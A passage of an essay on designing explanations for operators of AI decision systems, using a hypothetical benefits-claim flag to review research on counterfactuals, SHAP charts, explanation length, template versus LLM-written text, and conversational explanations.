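A question such as "Why did the system flag this claim?" has several possible answers, depending on the alternative the operator has in mind. Suppose two neighbours have recently moved house, and the system flags only one of their claims. The move may have raised both scores, but it can't explain why the system treated the claims differently. A second employer listed on only one claim might explain the difference. In a contrastive question, the operator states the alternative by asking why the system produced this output rather than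 a specific other one. The answer can then leave out everything the two cases have in common.

The alternative that an explanation compares the output with should come from the operator's decision. A data scientist may want to know why a claim scored 0.91 rather than the average. A caseworker deciding whether to suspend payment needs the facts that distinguish a claim she should suspend from one she should keep paying.

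Counterfactual explanations seem well suited to such questions, because they show a change that would have led to the other output. Cau and Spano tested them with 288 online participants, who on average had little experience of approving loans. After a practice session, each participant accepted or rejected eight applications. One group had no AI. Another saw the system's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy. Four more groups saw the same information plus one type of explanation: similar applications, a SHAP chart, an if-then rule or three counterfactual versions of the application. The system was right about five of the eight applications.

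Cau and Spano expected the SHAP chart to produce the most accurate decisions, but it did not. They say in the abstract that counterfactuals improved accuracy, but that result missed their own threshold for significance. Because they were testing several hypotheses, they had decided in advance to require a p-value below 0.01, and the p-value for counterfactuals was 0.0149. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large if there were no real effect.) They also describe the group without AI as the baseline, so some of the apparent gain may have come from the AI's prediction rather than the explanation.

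In a follow-up analysis, they looked at right and wrong predictions separately. They report that counterfactuals increased reliance on correct predictions, but also a trend towards lower accuracy on them. These cannot both be true as stated, because in a yes-or-no decision anyone who follows a correct prediction is right. The figures most likely mean that counterfactuals helped people reject wrong predictions and made almost no difference when the prediction was right. An operator needs that kind of help, so the idea deserves an experiment designed to test it. In this study, participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than the SHAP chart.

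The pooled evidence doesn't favour counterfactuals either. Haag estimates that they changed performance by −0.02 compared with showing the output alone, with a confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.21, so they could do modest harm or modest good. Haag found no significant difference between counterfactuals, feature attribution and examples, and suggests that how well an explanation fits the task matters more than its type. Counterfactuals may be better suited to exploring or learning about a problem than to classifying cases quickly.

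Counterfactuals are more clearly useful to applicants and claimants, who may be able to make the change that would alter the output. An operator can't make that change, so a counterfactual is most likely to help her when it points to a fact on file that might be wrong.

### The question for the flagged claim

The caseworker could suspend the payment, continue it, or make a quick check first, such as calling an employer. Most of the twelve factors on her screen would not affect her choice. She wouldn't suspend a payment because someone moved house four months ago, even if the bar for "months since last change of address" is long. She also doesn't need to know how the model weighs that factor in general.

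The number of employers is different. Suppose the agency's records show two employers in the past year, but the claim lists one. If the second job is real, the household may have undeclared wages, and suspending payment is easier to defend. If the records list one employer under two names, there are no extra wages, and the main reason for suspicion disappears. She can find out which is true by comparing the employers' registration numbers.

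An automatically generated counterfactual might have missed this. If the threshold for a flag is 0.90, a trivial change could bring a score of 0.91 below it. The system might correctly report that it would not have flagged the claim if the last change of address had been a month earlier, but that would not help the caseworker judge whether the household had been overpaid. The designer has to look for a fact that would reverse the caseworker's decision, which may not be the smallest change that would reverse the model's.

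The designer must also check that the number of employers contributed to this score. If it did not, the screen can still show the mismatch as evidence from the file, but must not present it as the reason for the flag. On some claims, no single fact will stand out because the score is the sum of many small contributions. The screen should then display a message that the system found no particular discrepancy, so that the caseworker doesn't waste time looking for one.

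Her decision could also depend on how often claims like this turn out to involve an overpayment, but that rate describes the score's reliability and should be reported as a separate number. The explanation of this claim has to identify which fact on record, if wrong, would be a reason to keep paying.

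## Limiting factors, figures and words

The fact an operator needs is harder to find when the screen shows other information, and most explanation methods produce a lot of it. A SHAP chart can have a bar for every input, software prints scores to as many decimal places as the programmer allows, and developers add terms and sentences. A designer can cut any of this, but each kind of cut has a drawback.

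Developers can reduce the number of factors in an explanation by training a model that uses fewer, but this may make the model less accurate. Designers can instead show only some of the model's factors. This keeps the model's accuracy but makes the explanation less faithful, because some factors that contributed to the score are missing.

Dropping decimal places usually does less harm. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) rounded the weights in a model of New York apartment prices to make them readable, and the model still accounted for 82% of the variation in prices. Rounding does more harm near a threshold. If the agency flags every claim scoring above 0.90, a claim at 0.904 is flagged and one at 0.896 is not, but the screen shows both scores as 0.90.

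A new concept is a term the operator has to learn before she can understand the explanation, such as "residential stability index". The designer can replace it with the facts it stands for, such as two moves in a year, though this takes a few more words.

Sentences that would be true of every output, such as "This score is based on the claimant's records", can be cut without loss. Qualifications need more care. "The system has no earnings data for August" is easy to cut because it doesn't explain the score, but it may change the caseworker's mind.

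### How much time each kind of complexity takes

Two closely related experiments measured which kinds of complexity slow readers down most. For *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) recruited 600 people online and analysed the answers of 452. For *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) recruited 900 people and analysed the answers of 367.

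Participants judged recommendations of food or medicine for aliens, so that nobody could rely on what they already knew. They saw facts about an alien, a recommendation, and an explanation written as if-then rules. Narayanan and colleagues asked participants whether the recommendation followed from the facts and the rules. Lage and colleagues also asked participants to work out a recommendation themselves and to say whether changing one fact would alter the answer.

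The researchers wrote the rules by hand so they could vary the number of lines, the number of new concepts and how often the same condition recurred. The table shows how much longer correct answers took with each change. The ranges cover the food and medicine versions.

| Change to the explanation | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.3–3.8 seconds | 1.0–1.2 seconds |
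| One more new concept | 4.6–8.4 seconds | 5.9–6.0 seconds |
| One more repetition of a condition | 2.1–2.4 seconds | 0.9–1.9 seconds (not significant) |
| Naming and defining a concept instead of writing it out each time | 11.8–15.3 seconds | 7.9–13.0 seconds |

The last row surprised the researchers, who had expected definitions to save time. One explanation defined "windy" as meaning that an alien was checking the news or coughing, then used "windy" in a later rule. People were faster when the rule repeated "checking the news or coughing". The definition added a line and may have made the rules harder to scan. This is a reason for the benefits agency to write "two employers in the past year" wherever it applies, even if a defined term would make the text shorter.

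The changes had much less effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues found no significant effect of length, new concepts or repetition. Narayanan and colleagues found hints that accuracy fell as explanations got longer and rose as they introduced more concepts, perhaps because new concepts made people concentrate.

Complexity may cause more mistakes at work than it did in these experiments, where the researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed and excluded people who failed the practice questions. In Lage and colleagues' experiment, this excluded most of the recruits. An agency can't exclude caseworkers who find its screen confusing. If an explanation takes 20 seconds longer to read, a caseworker who reviews 60 claims a day needs another 20 minutes. If she doesn't have that time, she will have to skim and may make more mistakes.

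These experiments also tested only whether a recommendation matched its explanation. They could not show whether people would notice that both were wrong.

### Two factors or eight, visible or hidden

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people catch more of a model's mistakes when it uses fewer factors. In four experiments, a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices. They all saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and those who had a model's help saw essentially the same predictions. Some were given a model that used only floor area and the number of bathrooms, and others were given one that used all eight facts. Some could see the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only its prediction.

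The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group without a model. People who could see the weights of the two-factor model were the best at guessing what it would predict, but this didn't help them use it. On ordinary apartments, their own estimates were about as far from the model's predictions as those of people who saw the eight-factor model without its weights. On average, participants would have made better estimates by copying the model.

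Participants then saw two unusual apartments that the model priced much too high. One had three bathrooms but only one bedroom. People who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who couldn't, and the number of factors made little difference. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US average, produced the same pattern.

One possible reason is that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and visible weights no longer made them worse at correcting it. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the price more than people without the message, and seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference.

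These results support hiding weights more than cutting factors. Reducing eight factors to two made the model easier to predict, which a caseworker seldom needs to do. It didn't help people catch mistakes, although one extra sentence about the unusual apartment did. People who saw all eight weights did worst on ordinary apartments in the first two experiments, but this evidence is weaker because the researchers hadn't planned the analysis in advance.

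The experiments used laypeople, one kind of task and one pair of models. People who saw the two-factor model may have thought it too crude, because they could see six facts that it did not use.

### Easy explanations of wrong advice

The main objection to short explanations is that they could make wrong advice more convincing. The antidepressant experiment that Barot and the EDPS cite supports this, but less strongly than their summaries suggest.

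Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, gave each of their 220 clinicians 17 patient descriptions. Five came without advice. The other 12 came with a simulated recommendation, which was wrong in a third of cases. Some recommendations had no explanation, and others had one of three kinds:

- a sentence with almost no information, saying that recommendations were based on the patient's diagnostic codes;
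- four facts from the patient's history that had contributed to the recommendation;
- prescribing rules written by experts, such as preferring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia.

Five specialists had rated each drug as a poor (0), fair (0.5) or best (1) choice for each patient. The clinicians' average scores were:

| What the clinician saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No recommendation | 0.357 |
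| Wrong recommendation, no explanation | 0.298 |
| Wrong recommendation, uninformative sentence | 0.311 |
| Wrong recommendation, four facts | 0.262 |
| Wrong recommendation, prescribing rules | 0.327 |

The clinicians scored significantly lower with wrong advice plus four facts than with no advice. Their scores with the four facts were only 0.036 lower than with the same wrong advice alone, and Jacobs and colleagues do not report this difference as significant. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that adding an easy explanation to wrong advice lowered scores further. It also didn't compare shorter and longer versions of the same explanation.

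Long explanations can mislead people too. Narayanan and colleagues summarise a 2015 study by Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan in which overly detailed explanations from a clinical system increased both trust and overreliance. Short explanations, or none, prevented overreliance but reduced trust.

The objection may still matter more for non-experts. Clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who said they were extremely familiar with it. Most of the advice was right, so following it did not make the first group worse overall. Scores tended to be lower among clinicians who knew more about machine learning.

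### Whether the operator can check the output

An explanation can be quick to read and still give the operator no way to check the output. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments, with 731 people, on explanations that made checking easier. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI, normally right 80% of the time, suggested an exit. Some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze, and the route went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

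Participants had to solve the maze to check a suggested exit, unless the route was highlighted, in which case they only had to follow the line and check whether it crossed a wall. Highlighting the route made no difference to overreliance on small and medium mazes, but reduced it on the largest, which was 50 squares by 50.

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain from a right answer. In a later experiment, participants relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer paid more. This trade-off could also account for earlier studies in which explanations made no difference. An explanation of a reading-comprehension answer hardly makes checking easier if it takes as long to read as the passage.

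The researchers also tried different forms of explanation. Instead of seeing the route highlighted, some participants received it as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right", which they had to trace onto the maze themselves. Across these experiments, overreliance fell more when the explanation took less effort to use.

Verifiability could explain why these results differ from those of Jacobs and colleagues. A highlighted route and a list of four facts are both quick to take in. Anyone can see whether the route crosses a wall, but a clinician who confirms that the four facts are in the patient's history still doesn't know whether they are good reasons to prescribe the drug. The prescribing rules gave clinicians more to check, because they could compare each rule with the patient. Clinicians who received wrong advice did best with these rules, as we would expect if verifiability matters,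 but the differences between the types of explanation were not significant. A proper test would give clinicians equally short explanations, only some of which let them check the advice.

Checking is also likely to be harder at the benefits agency than in a maze. Vasconcelos and colleagues made sure that every wrong suggestion came with a visible mistake. A SHAP chart has nothing like the maze's walls to check it against, so the chart for a wrongly flagged claim may look just like the chart for a rightly flagged one, even if it is perfectly faithful to the model. The caseworker needs to compare the chart with outside information, such as the two employers' registration numbers.

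For each line on the screen, the designer can therefore ask what the operator would look at to find out that the line was wrong or didn't justify the flag. If she would have nothing to look at, the line may make the flag more persuasive without making it easier to check, and it should stay only if it tells her how much to rely on the output.

### When people want more detail

Operators may object to a short explanation even when it serves them well. In *Explainable agency*, Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested explanations from a system that draws conclusions such as whether a ship is fishing illegally. Their software shortened the explanations in stages, removing one kind of information at a time. In a study with 123 members of the public and five industry experts, people generally preferred the fuller versions, as long as these left out the low-level steps of logical reasoning. They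 also gave lower ratings to explanations containing common knowledge or unnecessary background. Readers differed in how much background they needed, and the experts did not need it.

This study measured satisfaction, so it can't show which version would have led to better decisions. Blom and colleagues also describe experiments by Bechlivanidis and colleagues in which people preferred more detailed explanations even when they considered the detail irrelevant. A designer who adds a factor whenever operators ask for more could easily end up with twelve factors again.

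Some additional information is important enough to include even if it makes the screen harder to understand. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested adding information about an AI system's racial bias to its recommendations. They asked 48 people in the United States to grant or deny parole to candidates with profiles adapted from real criminal records. Each participant decided some cases alone, some with a simulated AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart. The chart showed how biased the AI was, in which direction, and how much each factor contributed to the bias.

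Adding the chart to the recommendation lowered the system's average score on a standard usability questionnaire from 72.8 to 65.2 out of 100. Part of the drop may have come from fatigue, because participants made 32 decisions with the chart and only 16 without it.

The gain in fairness is less certain than the title suggests. Daish and colleagues measured how much each person's accuracy differed between Black and white candidates. The average gap was 27 percentage points when people decided alone, 17 with the recommendation and 11 with the chart. But people made only eight decisions alone, four for each racial group, so one mistake could change a person's gap by 25 points, compared with about six points over 32 decisions.

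If people were right 60% of the time for both groups, roughly the overall rate, chance alone would produce average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points, close to the reported figures. Daish and colleagues say a simulation before the study showed no significant problem from the different numbers of decisions, but an experiment with equal numbers would be much more convincing.

Even if the chart makes decisions fairer, an agency might not need to show all of it. A caseworker could use a warning that the system wrongly flags claims from a particular group more often than claims from other groups, but she is less likely to need a bar showing how much each factor contributes to that bias.

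### Details behind a click

Progressive disclosure seems to offer both a short explanation and a full one. The screen shows the essentials first, and the operator can open further layers. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest a similar design that hides a model's weights until someone asks for them, but they did not test it.

*Less or More* (Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a test. In the study, 44 people used a simulated smartwatch that recommended everyday actions, such as opening an app. One version explained its recommendations in ordinary sentences. Another reduced each explanation to four items: what the user was doing, with what object, where, and why. A third showed these items automatically when the system's confidence was low, and otherwise only when the user asked.

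People acted faster and found the explanation easier to read when it had only four items. They were also more likely to accept the recommendation if the items were always visible, though this may not mean they made better choices. People were less satisfied with the short explanations and missed the detail of the full sentences. They liked controlling when explanations appeared, but opening them took extra work, and this version improved their trust and satisfaction less than the one with the items always visible.

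That extra work is the main risk of progressive disclosure. An operator who already believes a flag has little reason to look for more detail, so she is least likely to open the next layer when she is about to follow a wrong output. Suppose that on 50 of every 1,000 flagged claims, the fact that should stop the caseworker from suspending payment is on the second layer. If she opens that layer on 10% of claims, roughly at random, she will find the fact on about five of those 50 claims and miss it on the other 45.

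Opening the second layer automatically when confidence is low would help with some of these claims, but not when the system is confident and wrong. The outlier message in the apartment experiment suggests a different trigger, an unusual case. For example, an agency could show a warning whenever a claim involves a type of work that was rare in the model's training data.

Further layers are safest for material that caseworkers don't need for the decision at hand, such as the full list of weights. The agency should also record how often caseworkers open each layer. If they rarely open one, the designer should assume that they haven't read its contents.

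### From twelve factors to three

The hypothetical caseworker's chart has twelve factors. If the model's average score is 0.20, the factors' weights must add up to 0.71 to reach a score of 0.91. The designer asks whether each factor could change what the caseworker does, and whether the caseworker could check it.

| Factor | Weight | Could it change her decision? | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
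| Employers in the past year | +0.26 | Yes, if both names belong to one employer | Main screen |
| Months since last change of address | +0.15 | No | Second layer |
| Months since income was last confirmed | +0.10 | Yes, if there is a recent payslip in the file | Main screen |
| Adults registered at the address | +0.08 | Yes, if one of them has moved out | Main screen |
| Eight other factors together | +0.12 | No | Second layer |

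Showing only the three factors with the largest weights would have kept the change of address on the screen and removed the number of adults, which she can check.

The three remaining factors account for 0.44 of the 0.71, or about 62%. A chart with only these three bars would wrongly suggest that they explain the whole score. The designer can remove the weights and add a line saying that nine other facts also contributed. This gives readers less information than the original chart, but makes it clear that the list is incomplete.

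Sorting the factors is not enough, because some of the most important information has no weight. The designer needs a rule for what must always stay: never cut anything that would change what the operator does or how far she should rely on this output. In practice, this covers at least four things:

- data that is missing or out of date;
- a known limit of the model that applies to this case;
- a fact on file that counts against the output;
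- a feature that makes the case unlike those the model learned from.

The rule also applies to combined factors. The eight combined factors add up to only 0.12, but one of them could have a large negative weight that the others cancel out. If that factor reflects a fact that supports the claimant and that the caseworker can check, it belongs on the main screen.

After these cuts, the screen might contain:

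- Records show two employers in the past year, but the claim lists one. Compare their registration numbers.
- The agency last confirmed the household's income 14 months ago. Look for a more recent payslip.
- The address register lists three adults, but the claim lists two. Look for a notice that someone has moved out.
- Missing: earnings data for August.
- Known problem: the system counts an employer twice if the company has changed its name.
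- Nine other facts also contributed to the score.

This version is wordier than the original chart, but each of the first three lines gives the caseworker something to do. The known problem may matter most, because it gives her an innocent explanation for the largest factor. It should appear only on claims with more than one employer, because caseworkers would probably stop reading it if it appeared on every claim. The designer still has to test the wording and decide which figure, if any, to put beside these lines.

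Three factors were left on this claim, but the experiments don't support a fixed maximum. The psychologist George Miller's 1956 estimate that people can hold about seven items in working memory, which designers sometimes cite, doesn't set one either, because an operator doesn't have to memorise a list that stays on the screen. If another claim has five facts that could change the decision, the screen should show all five.

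## Writing the explanation in ordinary language

The designer wrote the lines on the caseworker's screen by hand for one claim, but an agency that flags thousands of claims needs software to write them. For each claim, SHAP produces a table in which every row has a column name from the database, a value and a weight, such as n_emp_12m, 2 and +0.26. The software can turn these rows into sentences with a fixed template or pass them to a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

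### Fixed templates

A template is a sentence with gaps and a set of rules for filling them. For the row about employers, the rules might work like this:

1. Look up the column name and value in a phrase list that caseworkers have helped to write. The entry for n_emp_12m and 2 is "Records show two employers in the past year."
2. Turn the sign of the weight into a verb. A plus becomes "This raised the score", and a minus becomes "This lowered the score".
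3. Turn the size of the weight into a comparison. The largest weight adds "more than any other fact", and smaller ones add "by less".
4. Add the matching fact from the claim: "The claim lists one."
5. Add something to check: "Compare the employers' registration numbers."

The order of information in the template matters because the model used the number of employers on record and may never have received the number on the claim. If the template gave both numbers before saying "This raised the score", caseworkers would think the model had detected the mismatch.

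Forrest, Sripada and colleagues (2018), in *Towards making NLG a voice for interpretable Machine Learning*, built an early template of this kind for a neural network that accepted or refused loans. (NLG, or natural language generation, is the automatic writing of text.) Their software sorted LIME's weights from most to least influential and put each factor into a sentence. The sentences kept the direction and rough size of each effect, but they also kept the database's labels. The text attributed the largest contribution to "the variable 'current account' with the value of 'in debit'". It also listed "duration" with the value "24" as a minor influence, without explaining that this meant a 24-month loan.

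### Text from a language model

An LLM doesn't need a phrase for every value. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) gave five LLMs a prompt that contained:

- a description of the data and of what the model predicts;
- an explanation of SHAP values;
- the person's details, with typical values among people who got a favourable result;
- the three factors with the largest weights;
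- instructions on content and style.

LLMs wrote explanations for 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, employment and education. One compared the 48 months a loan applicant had requested with the much shorter average of about 18 months among approved applicants. A template would include that comparison only if a designer had written a rule for it.

The designer gives up a lot of control in return. If each of the agency's twelve factors has five value phrases, two directions and two size phrases, the template can produce 240 different sentences about them, and a caseworker could read them all before the system goes live. Nobody can read all of an LLM's possible explanations in advance, because it may word each one differently.

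Templates are also easier to keep faithful. A mistake in the phrase list will appear on every claim with that value, so somebody will probably notice it, whereas an LLM's mistakes can turn up anywhere. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, tried to catch these automatically. One LLM wrote a text, another step extracted the rank, direction and value that the text gave each factor, and an ordinary program compared these with the SHAP table. The first LLM then received a list of errors and tried again. In the best-performing set-up, three rounds reduced the number of unfaithful texts by 90%.

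Whether that is good enough depends on how many first drafts contained errors. If 10% did, 1% would still contain one after the revisions. A caseworker who reviews 60 claims a day would then read about three faulty explanations in a five-day week, and they would look the same as the correct ones.

A template takes staff time to set up and to update whenever the model's factors change. An LLM needs less preparation, but the agency has to run it and check its text for every claim. The agency also has to give the LLM at least part of the claimant's record, which raises data protection questions if an outside company runs the LLM.

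LLMs can also write differently about different groups. Van den Bulck and colleagues generated each explanation several times, including, leaving out or swapping a protected characteristic such as sex or age. When they included it, the LLMs gave less explanation to some groups that have historically faced discrimination or negative stereotypes, or wrote about them more negatively. Leaving the characteristic out removed most of these differences.

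This measure did not solve a separate accuracy problem. Certain values in people's records led the LLMs to write plausible but false statements, and those values were more common in some groups. A more faithful LLM removed the resulting difference in accuracy between groups, so an agency would need both measures. A template gives two claimants the same sentences if their values and weights are the same.

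An LLM can also comment on a case without receiving any weights, but then its text does not explain the score. *From Text to Trust* (2025) describes a randomised experiment in which people saw an LLM's analysis of each factor in a decision. The analyses didn't significantly improve people's decisions, whether they appeared one at a time or all together. Accuracy rose and overreliance fell when an algorithm selected which analyses to show, based on their predicted effect on the person's decision.

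A template is the better choice for a model with twelve factors. The agency could still use an LLM once to draft the phrase list, then have caseworkers correct it.

### Common faults and how to find them

The most serious fault is wording an association as a cause. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, point out that feature importance shows only correlations between factors and predictions. A small change in wording can turn "two employers raised the score" into "a second job led to an overpayment". Writers can check for this by searching the text for "because", "due to", "led to" and similar words, and looking at what each sentence presents as the effect. The explanation can say that a factor raised or lowered the score, but the weights are no evidence that the factor caused anything outside the model.

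Invented reasons are harder to find because they often sound sensible. SHAP can show that a recent move raised the score, but not why the model learned to treat moves that way. An LLM may add its own explanation, such as "which suggests an unstable household". To check for this, the writer can note beside each statement the SHAP table row or file record that supports it, and delete any statement that has neither.

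This check is difficult to automate. He and Martens's program compares only rank, direction and value, so a made-up reason would pass. They also describe an earlier attempt to measure plausibility by perplexity (how improbable a text is according to a language model), which did not work when the assumptions were part of full paragraphs. Even a good measure of plausibility would miss a plausible but false reason.

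Written explanations can also misstate the direction or size of an effect. In one of He and Martens's examples, an LLM explaining a prediction about a student gave the wrong value for how often the student went out, reversed the effect of weekend drinking and swapped the order of two factors. Surprising effects are probably the easiest to get backwards. In Forrest and colleagues' example, a history of delayed payments counted slightly in favour of the loan, and an LLM or a human editor could easily mistake this for an error and reverse it.

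A writer can check direction and size by asking someone who hasn't seen the weights to read the text and write down which way each factor pushed the score and which mattered most. The writer then compares those answers with the table. An LLM can do the reading, as in He and Martens's system. *How good is my story?* (2024) reports a test of this method. The researchers shuffled the weights among the factors before an LLM wrote the texts, so that the texts would be wrong, and the check flagged every one. It also flagged eight of 60 texts that should have been faithful. Seven of those eight contained real mistakes or were too vague to show a factor's rank or direction, and one was a false alarm.

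Database column names are the simplest fault to fix. The writer can search the text for labels that appear in the database but not on the agency's forms, and for numbers without units. The writer can then ask a caseworker to show where in the file she would find each fact. If she can't, the phrase needs rewriting, even if every word in it is ordinary.

### Text compared with tables and charts

People tend to like text explanations. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2023), a review of 48 articles, lists natural language among the forms of interaction that users trust. This gives reason to expect that operators will accept text explanations, but not that they will make better decisions with them.

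In the newest experiment, *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven charts and images that explained AI outputs, once on their own and once with text from an LLM. The text raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, and trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. Ratings rose most among people who seldom used explanation tools. But this experiment also didn't test whether participants understood the charts or could tell a right prediction from a wrong one.

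Some of the extra trust may have come from the text's content. The prompt told the LLM to end with how the explanation helps real users and to include any relevant improvements in accuracy. The resulting text beside an image of a circuit board said that such images had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% in an earlier study. This claim could increase trust without making the image clearer. Agencies should keep claims about a system's benefits out of explanations of individual cases.

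Forrest and colleagues tested comprehension, with mixed results. They explained the same refused loan to 16 people with a table of LIME weights and to 23 people with the template's text. The group with the text rated their own understanding higher, at 4.35 out of 5 compared with 3.63. But they were worse at identifying the factors that favoured the loan, scoring 64% compared with 90%. One likely reason is that the plus and minus signs in the table show at a glance whether a factor helped or hurt, whereas the text put all the favourable factors in its last sentence.

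The text was more effective where it added up the weights for the reader. It gave the total influence as 81% for refusing credit and 19% for giving it, and its readers were better at recognising that the decision had not been close. These percentages are shares of the weights, but some readers could have taken 81% as the chance that the applicant would not repay. This was a small online survey about one decision, and nearly all the participants had degrees. The researchers deliberately chose a refusal that was wrong but did not ask whether anyone should challenge it, a question they suggest for future work.

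Experiments that measured decisions don't give text a clear advantage either. Silva and colleagues (2022) had 286 people answer multiple-choice questions about short stories with an assistant that was sometimes wrong. Participants saw one of seven types of explanation or none. They rated counterfactuals, similar cases and sentences as better explanations than a table of probabilities, but accuracy, time taken and agreement with the assistant didn't differ significantly between the groups. With about 36 people in each group, the experiment could have missed modest differences.

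In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025) asked 30 people to direct a car through a city in a driving simulator. An assistant suggested turns and was wrong about 30% of the time. It explained its suggestions with a sentence, a highlighted picture of the road or a decision tree. Participants liked the sentences best and accepted wrong advice less often with them than with the pictures. But they made more mistakes in a row with sentences than with decision trees, perhaps because a tree made it easier to see what they had missed the first time. The trees took longer to read.

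The researchers consider language the best form overall for this task. However, they wrote the explanations by hand and put a telltale sign, such as a mention of the weather, in the wrong ones. Participants had learned to look for these signs, and a stray word is easy to spot in a short sentence. A caseworker's screen won't contain such a sign when the flag is wrong.

The experiment closest to professional work is *Fool Me Once?* by Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024). The participants were 85 doctors and medical students who had some training in reading chest X-rays but were not radiologists. An AI system suggested one finding for each X-ray, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Each participant judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions:

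- the suggestion alone;
- the suggestion with a saliency map, a coloured overlay showing which parts of the image influenced the AI most;
- the suggestion with a written explanation;
- the suggestion with both.

Across all the X-rays, accuracy didn't differ significantly between the conditions. But when the AI's suggestion was wrong, participants with text alone were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those with the map and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. Participants still ranked text first and maps last. They also thought the version with maps was less accurate than the version with text, although the same AI made all the suggestions.

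Text explanations were most misleading when they were largely correct. Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was medically accurate. Participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with a wrong suggestion when it came with a highly rated explanation than when it came with none. The same could happen with benefits claims, where an explanation such as "Records show two employers" may be true of a household that has never been overpaid.

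Text and maps together did best when right suggestions came with good explanations and wrong suggestions came with poor ones. Accuracy was then 6.3 points higher than with no explanation and 7.1 points higher than with text alone. Each X-ray took about 43 seconds with both, almost the same as with text alone and 7 seconds longer than with no explanation. The combination had no such benefit when a wrong suggestion came with a good explanation, and a designer can't know in advance which cases those will be.

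*Engaging with AI* by Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) also compared text with visual explanations, but it is less useful. It had only 18 people in each condition, and its abstract and results section are inconsistent about whether text improved decisions.

A saliency map may help because it directs the reader to a place in the X-ray that she can examine herself. A bar chart of SHAP weights would not do this for a caseworker, since it only repeats what is already in the text. Showing the two entries in the employer register side by side would come closest. None of these experiments tested this, but research on LLMs that answer questions offers some support for it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that giving sources reduced overreliance on wrong answers and increased appropriate reliance on right ones. The researchers do not expect poor sources or broken links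 to have this benefit.

They also found that inconsistencies in an explanation could alert people to an unreliable answer, so designers should be careful not to remove them when polishing the text. If the address register lists three adults and the claim lists two, the caseworker needs to see both numbers, even though a single number would read better.

### Explanations as conversation

A designer could let operators ask for what they want to know instead of giving them text chosen in advance. TalkToModel, which Slack and colleagues presented in 2023, lets people type questions and follow-ups about a model's predictions. Truss and colleagues cite it as evidence that conversation can improve task performance, but they note that such systems rely on users knowing which questions to ask.

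Later evidence is less encouraging. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), 306 people used an AI system to help them decide on loan applications. The researchers compared explanations given in a conversation with those on a dashboard, and also tested an LLM-based conversation. People relied on the system more, but not always when they should have. Their understanding and trust were strongly correlated with how much they relied on it, so a decision-maker who says the conversation helped her understand the system may just be following it more often.

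Work on systems that use LLM agents to explain AI outputs has grown quickly, but testing has not kept up. He and Martens report that most of the recent systems focus on conversation, and that researchers typically test them with a single LLM. An agency that uses a different LLM, or whose supplier updates the model, can't assume that the results will still hold.

Another weakness of conversational explanations is that a caseworker who already believes a flag has little reason to ask about it, just as she would have little reason to click to see an explanation. If she does ask, she may want to know something that can't be determined from the model, such as whether the claimant is hiding a job, and an LLM could still produce a fluent answer.

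A small set of fixed questions would be safer than an open text box. Buttons could offer "Which record is this from?", "What data is missing?" and "What are the other nine facts?", with answers from the same templates as the main screen. Anything she needs on every claim should already be on the main screen. Open conversation is better suited to training or a complicated appeal, where people have more time and can check the answers.

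### Choosing between text, a visual and neither

Text alone is suitable when one or two sentences can state a fact that the operator can look up. For example, "The agency last confirmed the household's income 14 months ago" needs a link to the record but no chart. If the operator has to compare several factors that push in different directions, a short table will probably work better than a paragraph, because readers in Forrest and colleagues' study missed the favourable factors.

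Text with a visual is better when the evidence itself is visual, such as a scan, a photograph or a pattern of payments over time. The visual should show the evidence with the relevant part marked, so that the operator can compare it with the text. A chart of the model's weights is a poor substitute, and adding text to it may make operators feel that they understand it without improving their understanding.

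Neither is worth showing if the operator can't check it and it wouldn't change what she does. The same goes for LLM-written text that the agency can't check.

### The flagged claim in words

For the hypothetical claim, an LLM might write a paragraph like this one, which contains each of the faults:

> An elevated N_EMP_12M triggered a flag on this claim. The claimant took a second job without declaring it, which led to an overpayment. A recent move suggests that the household is unstable. INC_CONF_MTHS (14) and N_ADULTS_REG (3) were also significant factors. Suspend payment while the agency investigates.

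It reads smoothly, and both numbers in it are correct. A better version, from a template, would be:

> The system flagged this claim for review. Nobody has confirmed an overpayment.
>
> These three facts raised the score, the first more than any other:
>
> - Records show two employers in the past year, but the claim lists one. Compare the employers' registration numbers, because the system counts an employer twice if the company has changed its name.
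> - The agency last confirmed the household's income 14 months ago. Look for a more recent payslip.
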